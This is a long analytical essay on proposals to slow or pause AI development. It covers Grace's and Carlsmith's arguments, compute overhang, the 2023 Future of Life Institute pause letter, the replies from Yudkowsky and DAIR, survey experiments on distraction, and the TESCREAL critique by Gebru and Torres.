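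In 2026, Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* built on Grace's analysis. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He imagines that the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too, because extinction is slightly less likely if you win and you would rather win anyway. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. He likens this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will chase a hare alone if he expects the other to leave. Announcing that the other side is bound to cheat can therefore start the race.

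The weak point of such models, Carlsmith also notes, is that the players may disagree about the danger. A government that thinks the risk is negligible will build AI regardless of what its rival does, and would reject a rival's offer of a mutual slowdown.

### Careful developers might lose their lead

In comments on Grace's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the concern that a partial slowdown could restrain the wrong companies. If the public demanded limits on the computing power of companies that openly aim at AGI, the limits might miss companies that dismiss the idea of AGI and say they are only building powerful tools. Companies with safety teams would then slow down while the others caught up. According to *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, people who fear AI talk about a race partly because they want companies that care about alignment to reach the dangerous level first.

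Grace doubted that the winner's good intentions would matter much if nobody knew how to align the system. She also built a simple spreadsheet model to test whether a careful developer should race against a reckless one. In one example, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in mediocre values. The reckless developer puts everything into speed and is slightly more likely to spoil a success. If the careful developer puts everything into safety, its chance of winning drops from 50% to zero, but its rival gets half the benefit of that safety work. Working only on safety is still the best choice, because a win by a half-safe rival is better than a race between two unsafe developers.

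That conclusion assumes that the rival would use the safety research. In a conversation Grace reports, a friend doubts that it would, and Grace says the models probably aren't very good. Still, they show that "the other side is racing" does not by itself settle whether to race.

She also complained about the word "we" in these discussions. She argued that people who say "we" can't slow down because China would win are advising the American government, though they may have no more influence there than elsewhere. And if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, she added, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

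A national law is a simpler answer to Shah's worry, because it can bind careful and careless companies alike. Carlsmith compares such rules to those for aircraft and nuclear power, where a company must satisfy an outside body before it proceeds. He has more hope for them than for international agreements, though he is still fairly pessimistic. Shah's point still matters for how legislators write the rules, because a company could escape a limit on those that profess to be building AGI by avoiding the word. A limit based on what systems can do would still cover that company.

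The question of who leads is harder between countries. Carlsmith thinks AI safety writers have been too unwilling to admit that restraint might hand a lasting advantage to authoritarian governments. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises a more hopeful case by Scott Alexander. In 2022 Alexander had listed the arms race among his objections to slowing AI, but in a later essay he reckoned that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, and that safety regulation would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. A lead that large would easily survive the added cost, but not a long halt by one side alone.

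### The overhang

Shah's other main objection was that a pause would create an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by using more computing power, if they wanted to and were free to do so. If governments banned more capable AI for five years and then lifted the ban completely, developers could immediately use the better chips made in the meantime to train far larger systems than before. Progress that would have taken years might arrive in months, leaving people less time to notice problems and adapt.

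Better algorithms add to the effect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year ban on large training runs, the same computers would achieve about eight times as much by the end, even without new chips. A pause that stops only the largest runs and leaves other research alone is therefore most likely to end with a jump in capabilities.

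AI Impacts later looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found none, apart from a partial and short-lived case in land speed records. In the comments, a reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the building of battleships between the world wars. After the treaty collapsed, the United States built warships at enormous speed and filled its new carriers with aircraft that had kept improving while the treaty was in force. The post's author looked into this and found a possible overhang for the American navy, perhaps one for the Italian navy, and none for the other great powers, but the data on ship tonnage were too unreliable to settle the question. Another commenter said America would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan.

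This history is only mildly reassuring. A reader on the AI Impacts site expected many technologies to show no overhang, because research into the technology itself limits their progress. AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

An overhang doesn't cancel the delay, however. After a five-year halt, AI may advance unusually fast, but it would still be behind where five years of uninterrupted work would have taken it. Governments can also lift restrictions gradually. Carlsmith prefers a system in which developers need approval at each new level of capability, so that those with many unused chips aren't allowed to use them all at once. That would reduce the jump for as long as the system lasts. If it collapsed, for instance because of a war, the overhang would be as dangerous as Shah feared.

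*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI company Conjecture, argues that people who justify advancing AI as a way to prevent overhangs should have to meet a higher standard of proof, because there are already strong incentives to advance AI and far weaker ones to work on alignment. This is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't settle how large a jump in capabilities an overhang would cause.

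### Keeping a slowdown in force

The naval treaty also shows how governments get around agreements. American designers found ways to build better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty. Commenters added that the Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme after signing the convention banning such weapons.

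Grace thought that rules could slow AI even if regulators understood it badly, because clumsy regulation usually makes things slower and obstructing a field takes much less knowledge than improving it. A commenter saw a tension between this and her view that people should choose good technologies over bad ones. Rules written by regulators who understand AI badly will probably slow cancer diagnosis along with everything else. Someone who wants less AI in general can accept that more easily than Grace, who hoped to keep the useful kinds.

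By 2026 the argument over enforcement had become more numerical. Carlsmith thinks governments could control computing power quite well, because a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that has stopped after a little over three halvings, or about 27 months. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. The eight-month figure is an estimate with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold gap might take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years to close.

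A pause would probably lengthen these times, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, but AI systems that do research themselves could shorten them. Catching every secret project would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening, and he also worries that a body strong enough to restrain AI everywhere might concentrate power dangerously. He concludes that a large coalition could maintain a pause for a few years, perhaps a fair bit longer, and that a pause of several decades may be impossible. Proposals from 2026 for verifying an agreement are meant to make a pause more likely to last.

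Letting development restart creates a further difficulty. To judge whether a new American system is safe, international inspectors might need to see how it works. If any of them passed what they learned to China, the inspection would speed up a secret Chinese programme. A permanent ban on everyone avoids this problem, which gives it a practical advantage over a temporary pause.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

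One objection to a slowdown is that safety researchers may learn little from the extra time until they have dangerous systems to study. If so, it would be better to move quickly now and save the delay for later, as in Bostrom's 2026 plan. Grace listed this objection without claiming to refute it, and thought the considerations could go either way.

Matuschak suggests in *Slow down AI* that some kinds of research benefit more from advanced models than others. Training a model on human ratings of its answers probably teaches researchers more when the model is advanced. But much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a neural network do, has come from very small systems. A pause on the largest models would barely affect that work.

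Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are few and slow. A halt that came before such systems existed, or that denied them computing power, would waste much of the time it gained. He therefore wants any agreement to allow for them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagree. By Carlsmith's account, they think people are not yet clever enough to solve alignment and should use the time to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith thinks such enhancement would take more than a decade if it relied on changes to biological brains, longer than he expects a pause to last.

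The method used to make AI safe determines how long a pause must last and which AI systems must keep running during it. Carlsmith's own plan requires quite advanced AI to run throughout.

### The future in Grace's essay

Grace tentatively thought people should try to slow AI, but she argued mainly that they should think about doing so. A few months later, in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she was still asking whether slowing was good and whether it should apply to the start of training runs or to releases. About a year after the essay appeared, one reviewer called it among the most important posts of 2022 on the forum LessWrong and said that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it was published.

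The same reviewer was uneasy about the allies this goal attracted. Some people supported slowing AI because of lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or damaged romantic relationships, but the reviewer thought such arguments would count against a huge share of all technology. The reviewer wanted a strong presumption in favour of technological progress, with an exception for the risk of extinction. That lends some support to critics who say the safety community doesn't question an AI-filled future. It is one person's opinion, though, and the reviewer thought allying with people who had these other worries was probably a good idea.

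Grace told readers who love technology that keeping a deadly AGI out of their "techno-utopia" is "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste there". She argued that people who want the best technological future should be choosy about what goes into it. She hoped that narrow AI could still bring longer lives and better medicine. She also wrote, "You probably aren't going to avoid AGI forever", and thought it was wild to fear that a halt might never end.

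However, her argument does not require that future. A reader who wants no advanced AI at all can use her historical cases, her list of ordinary ways to slow a technology and her reply to the arms-race argument unchanged. Some of her reasons for delay would also apply, since a few years may bring new governments, new evidence and a change in public opinion. But that reader has no use for time to solve alignment, and would not welcome her assurance that the delay will end.

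Carlsmith openly defends an AI-filled future. He thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, because superintelligence could bring great benefits and protect civilisation from other dangers. He also thinks people will not have that choice, because someone will eventually get around any restraint. Anyone who rejects an AI-filled future has to answer both claims. Grace's historical cases help with the second, but most of them concern technologies that people held back for a few decades, and a permanent ban would have to last much longer.

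## The six-month pause letter and the reply from AI ethics researchers (2023)

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute put the idea of slowing AI to the general public in a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and newspapers were reporting on it a week later. Fortune (2023) noted that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped found the institute, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

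### The letter's demands and its questions

The Future of Life Institute wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the main developers. If they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The new safety protocols were supposed to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The institute also proposed measures that would outlast the pause, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

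Whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to measure. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which most researchers consider a good proxy for a model's power. But OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate the limit. The institute also admitted that new rules would take longer than six months to write. It hoped mainly that the competing companies would stop long enough to coordinate.

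Bengio and Russell signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It had also found that people had maliciously added names of others who never signed, after someone shared the letter on social media before its release. The total remains unclear, because Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, while the institute's page shows 31,810.

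The institute asked four questions before making any demands. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? It added that unelected tech leaders must not make such decisions.

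These questions are about where AI development should lead. Someone who wants to keep fulfilling work for people has a reason to reject AI that can do every job, however safe it is. But under the letter's demands, labs and experts would have spent the pause on safety protocols, and nobody would have had to ask the public how much work to leave to people. The institute ended the letter with the future it wanted, a long "AI summer" in which people reap the rewards of the powerful systems they already have, engineer them for everyone's benefit and give society a chance to adapt.

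### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

On 29 March TIME published an article by Yudkowsky, who had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. While the letter warned about AI that competes with people, Yudkowsky was worried about AI much smarter than people, and he expected that building it under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he thought nobody would survive this one. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would be far too short.

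He proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of graphics chips and track every chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training and lower the cap over the years to offset better algorithms. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

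Some people read this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied it in notes he added over the next two days, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for what he meant. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on AI leading to a future worth reaching, which counts against the claim about logic. He granted that an AI could in principle care about people, so he left open the possibility of building one someday, but he described no wonderful society that would follow. The one benefit he considered was AI trained solely on problems in biology, and he would give up that exception if it complicated the ban. Apart from extinction, he worried that companies might end up owning minds that ought to have rights, since nobody can tell whether a future model is conscious. A reader who wants no AGI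 at all could accept nearly everything in the article.

### The reply by the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote DAIR's statement of 31 March. Their 2021 paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", compares language models to parrots because, in their view, the models produce fluent text without understanding it. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in the letter's first footnote to support the statement that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The four researchers objected to this kind of language. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed these proposals.

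They also called longtermism a dangerous ideology and described the institute as a longtermist organisation. This objection bears only on the claim about motives, because even if they are right about the institute, a longtermist can still be correct that a particular machine is dangerous. The statement offers no evidence for its description of the institute's vision. The letter never mentions posthumans or space colonies, although its footnotes cite books by Bostrom and Tegmark that discuss such futures at length. Gebru made the case more fully in her later work with Torres on TESCREAL.

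The researchers also objected to a debate about a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They argued that both pictures exaggerate what AI systems can do and make people imagine a mind behind the text. People then trust the output too readily and blame the system for harm instead of the company that built it. This argument supports the claim about the letter's effect, because it concerns how the wording influences readers, regardless of what the institute intended. Later models have weakened the charge of exaggeration, but the point about responsibility still holds, because companies choose to build and release even the most capable systems.

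A footnote in the letter listed eugenics alongside human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous, as technologies with potentially catastrophic effects that society had paused. DAIR objected that eugenics is a real practice that has done harm since the 19th century.

According to the statement, the letter addressed none of the harms that AI systems were already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "None" is too strong, because the institute asked about propaganda and lost jobs and proposed watermarks and liability. But the letter did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material or the artists whose work companies took for training, and its pause would have left existing products on the market. These omissions support the claim about effect only if they changed what the public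 or lawmakers paid attention to.

The institute could have connected these harms to its own concerns. It cited *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which argues that AI already in use can worsen other threats to humanity through its effects on society and politics. On that view, someone who fears extinction has a reason to care about present harms too, but the letter does not develop the argument.

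DAIR's objection to "adapting" bears most directly on an AI-filled future. The Future of Life Institute wanted new institutions to cope with the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause", wording that treats the disruptions as certain. The four researchers replied that people have no duty to adjust to whatever a few privileged individuals decide to build, and that machines should work for people. The letter therefore gives the claim about logic some support. Yudkowsky's case for a halt does not depend on a good future with AI, but the Future of Life Institute wanted its pause to lead to a society that has adapted to AI. Planning for such a society makes sense only if it is desirable or unavoidable, and the institute argued for neither in the letter.

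The researchers also rejected the idea that the only choice was how fast to develop AI. They argued that companies race because they want profits, so regulation can change what companies do. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs, make synthetic media recognisable and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, artists and gig workers.

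The letter addressed the direction of AI research as well as its speed, so it supports the claim about effect less strongly than a letter about speed alone would. It called on researchers to turn from building ever-larger models to making existing ones more accurate, transparent and easier to interpret. DAIR's remedies would regulate an industry that goes on building AI. Neither document proposed that people refuse AI in some part of life, though DAIR's demand to include those affected leaves more room for refusal than the letter's protocols, which labs and experts would write.

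### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, emailed 143 of the signatories to find out what they believed. They wrote to the first hundred whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory associated with MIT. They asked for a 30-minute interview and offered an online form to people who had no time for one. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about a quarter. The students wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer-reviewed. They let the interviewees approve how it represented them.

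A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Many signed to get attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research firm, did not want OpenAI to stop its work but wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody could safely build anything stronger than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

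Several interviewees shared DAIR's worries. Winfield was angry that outsourced content moderators earn very little and get no psychological support for the traumatic material they see. Perilli feared that a narrow group of engineers would shape the answers people get worldwide, and Reiner said that a few companies were already more powerful than most small countries. Most of the interviewees brought up job losses.

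The claim about motives therefore looks wrong for most of these people, if it means that they wanted posthumans and space colonies. They did want a lot of AI, and Struckman and Kupiec describe most of them as technologists and enthusiasts first. But the study could easily have missed such hopes. The interviews covered hopes for AI's future, but the written form asked what excited people about AI "today", which was unlikely to draw out hopes for the distant future. The students also wrote to an unusually large number of people at MIT, where Tegmark teaches.

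The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the letter, did want an AI-filled future. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that if governments prevent an out-of-control superintelligence, China and the West will both be "spectacularly richer" thanks to an "opulence of goods and services produced by AI". The institute's newsletter that month, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, also promoted *Imagine A World*, its podcast about hopeful futures with AI. But in the same interview Tegmark rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, and compared calling it inevitable to telling a country that it is bound to lose a war.

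### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The charge that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms spread quickly in 2023. In June, an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The best test of the charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025).

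The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for gender and political ideology. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

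Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms. A minus sign would indicate that the headlines distracted people from those harms. The number in brackets is the adjusted p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. A dash means the paper reports no result.

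| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only clearly significant result, in the first study, counts against the charge, because reading about extinction made people rate AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harm. The drop in perceived impact in the second study is more awkward for Hoes and Gilardi, because it is the largest figure in the table and only just misses significance. It did not recur in the third study, but that study had no British participants and so did not fully repeat the second. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

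In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further, saying the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong, because the participants read a few headlines and rated each kind of harm separately, so they could be very worried about all of them. Lawmakers have limited days for hearings and editors have to choose what goes on the front page, and a survey of the public cannot show what they would drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

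Governments differed in how much attention they gave to present harms. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests for powerful models. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with misuse, loss of control and unpredictable advances, and only one dealt with the effects of AI on society. The British government said this was because other international and domestic processes could handle present harms better. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, after giving it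 $1 million for three years in 2021.

Even where money and attention did shift, someone would have to show that warnings of extinction caused the shift. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investors, whose money then made people more worried about fast progress. It also questions whether extra investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

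Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that these warnings have not produced a lasting public movement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, advocates of a pause have a practical reason to talk about the same harms as their critics.

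The experiments also don't test DAIR's point about speed. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about extinction, not about a pause, and none of the 19 outcomes they list is about whether people can still decline to build advanced AI. Someone might worry about both discrimination and extinction and still believe that the only open question is how fast to go. To test DAIR's point, researchers would need to show people the case for a pause, then ask whether they think an AI-filled future is avoidable and who should decide.

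### Six months without a pause

The companies did not pause. Gizmodo wrote that the letter had been "more like a firing gun". OpenAI went on to newer and more capable models, while Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed instead to hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and polls in which Americans preferred a slowdown. But Marcus said in the same statement that no new laws had passed and that no major company had committed to transparency about its training data, one of DAIR's requests.

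Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal had been to let people voice their anxiety about AI without being called Luddites, and he was overwhelmed by how well that had worked. The signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed that spring had not expected a pause either, which supports his account. The letter's effect on policy is harder to judge. According to the Future of Life Institute, UNESCO used it to press governments on its ethical principles for AI, but Congress might well have held hearings after ChatGPT even without the letter.

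Tegmark also said that people from far outside the field had started to object to "tech bros" deciding the future. If so, the letter brought more people into the debate, as DAIR had wanted. But this was only his impression, and DAIR's own statement may have encouraged some of those people to speak up.

Three years later, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) criticized the letter by pointing out that AI had spread and improved while "humans are still around". This objection is weak because the letter gave no date for a catastrophe.

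On the letter's first anniversary, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. He now gave more space to present harms, such as deepfake pornography, for which companies still had almost no legal liability. He repeated that humanity could enjoy a flourishing future with AI, but he saw no reason to think this required vastly more powerful and opaque models. He wanted the money to go to narrow systems, and to general-purpose ones that people can control, built to solve specific problems.

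## The argument that AI safety and the race to build AGI share one utopia (2023–2024)

About three weeks after Aguirre called for more funding for narrow AI systems, two critics of his institute, Gebru and Émile Torres, also recommended narrow systems in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 issue of the online journal First Monday. Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, and was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. Although they agreed with Aguirre about narrow AI, Gebru and Torres were not allies of his institute, and they argue that people who warn about AGI and people who race to build it belong to one movement and want the same future.

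This is the fullest version of the claim about motives. Torres had set out most of it in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Gebru joined them that summer for an online discussion, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

### Seven ideologies and one future

The letters of the acronym stand for seven ideologies, which Torres describes roughly as follows.

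| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to turn themselves into superior "posthumans" |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, active around 1990 and now mostly defunct |
| Singularitarianism | Technology will begin to advance faster than people can comprehend, perhaps because AI improves itself |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology, upload their minds and spread through space |
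| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better (the community around the forum LessWrong, not the older school of philosophy) |
| Effective altruism | People should do as much good as possible, often by calculating expected value |
| Longtermism | The value of what people do now depends mostly on its effects in the far future |

The argument runs in five steps.

1. The seven ideologies form a single bundle, because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people shaped several of them. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.
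2. The bundle descends from eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change populations by influencing who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering offered a way to alter individuals directly, and transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's list of existential risks included the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children than others. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and class prejudice are still widespread in the movement to build AGI.
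3. The same people and donors support both AI companies and groups that warn about AI. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and helped to found the Future of Life Institute. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel backed DeepMind and then OpenAI. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic.
4. They share a goal. They hope for abundance, immortality and a posthuman civilisation of trillions of people among the stars, and they see AGI as the most direct way to get there.
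5. People who fear AGI and people who want it quickly therefore disagree mainly about how likely it is to kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

The overlap of people and money is easy to document for the leading figures, but it does not show that AI safety and the race to build AGI share one utopia. Tallinn helped fund DeepMind's early growth, then helped found an institute that asked companies like DeepMind to stop training larger models. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but treats ideology as an equally important cause of the race. That may be a fair account of how the race began, since few ordinary investors would have funded AGI when most researchers laughed at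 the idea. Now that AI companies earn large sums, profit could keep the race going without ideology.

### Systems that engineers can test

Gebru and Torres also make an argument against AGI that doesn't depend on this history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a known kind of input and a right answer for each scan, so engineers can measure how often it is wrong. Nobody can list every use to check for a system meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

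If they are right, scientists could never reach the consensus on safety needed to lift a conditional ban, so the ban would become permanent in practice. Stop AI bases its case for a permanent ban on much the same point.

The contrast with narrow systems is a matter of degree, though. Developers test general models on many tasks and for particular dangers, but those tests can't show that no danger remains. A tumour detector can also fail on scans from a type of machine missing from its training data.

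A defined purpose doesn't make a system harmless. At the Truthdig event, Gebru's examples of harm included AI used against refugees at borders and face recognition that led to false accusations of crimes, both fairly narrow uses. A society could have an AI-filled future without AGI by putting a well-tested narrow system into every office, school and court, so the recommendation leaves open most of the question that critics accuse pause advocates of ignoring.

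### What Torres and Gebru say about a pause

In the first Truthdig article, Torres applied the argument to the 2023 letter, writing that the seven ideologies are "integral to understanding" why the Future of Life Institute was "frantically calling" for a pause. Torres saw one worldview behind the whole debate and placed the institute among the "moderate" positions, between "doomers" like Yudkowsky and accelerationists like the investor Marc Andreessen. They said that the institute "merely calls for a six-month 'pause' on AGI research", which overstates the letter, because its proposed pause covered only the largest training runs.

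Gebru told the Truthdig audience that the same people keep announcing utopia and apocalypse, which she called "two sides of the same coin". Her main example was Musk, who she said warns of an apocalypse whenever he cannot control a leading AI company, as he did after Google bought DeepMind and again after Microsoft invested in OpenAI. She added that he announced his own AI company the day after the pause letter, though he announced it in July of that year. If Gebru has read him correctly, his behaviour looks more like commercial self-interest than belief in a shared utopia, and it is weak evidence about the thousands of other people who signed the letter.

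A listener asked what policies people should support if they are sceptical of a pause. Gebru proposed measures against present harms, much like those in DAIR's 2023 statement. She said companies should have to prove that they have not trained their systems on stolen data and get people's permission before using their work, and that it should be harder for them to exploit workers. She said existing regulators could enforce most of this because AI companies do the same mundane things as other corporations. Neither she nor Torres argued at the event that a halt to training would itself do harm.

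Torres would go much further than the institute. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan quotes an article in which Torres says that advanced technology will almost certainly lead to a global catastrophe if it keeps developing at the current rate, and that the solution is "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Torres wants to halt AI because of the danger, and wants no AI utopia or posthuman civilisation afterwards, so their position is a counterexample to the claim about logic.

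Torres has better evidence about Yudkowsky. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people may die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". His TIME article had not mentioned this hope. The claim about motives is therefore partly true of the best-known advocate of a worldwide halt.

Yudkowsky could make his argument without appealing to a future among the stars. Suppose AGI would kill everyone with probability p, and preventing it would kill a fraction f of the people now alive. Someone who counts only those people should accept the deaths if f is smaller than p. Yudkowsky puts p close to 1 under present conditions, so he could accept even a terrible war for the sake of people now alive. If p were 10%, the same reasoning would rule out any war that killed more than a tenth of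 humanity. But someone who also counts trillions of future lives could accept nearly any number of deaths at that level of risk, as long as some people survived to rebuild.

Torres worries about this kind of reasoning. They left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent after deciding that a perfect future justified any means. The worry is reasonable when applied to anyone who would sacrifice many lives to remove a modest risk. It applies little to a law that stops a few companies from training larger models, because supporters could justify such a law without appealing to a vast future.

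### Who belongs to the bundle

In the first Truthdig article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" both as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle" and as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is much broader. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and reads LessWrong is linked to two of the ideologies, but may not want to live forever or settle other galaxies.

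Gebru and Torres had trouble naming a belief that all seven groups share. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists need not be transhumanists, and suggested that what the groups shared was a utilitarian urge to maximise something. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian. If both are right, members need not be transhumanists or utilitarians, and the groups are linked mostly by their history and social ties.

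Brennan accepts that the idea has some merit. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly all AI policy, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared commitment to voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Effective altruists often come to fear advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind AGI, similarly argues that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

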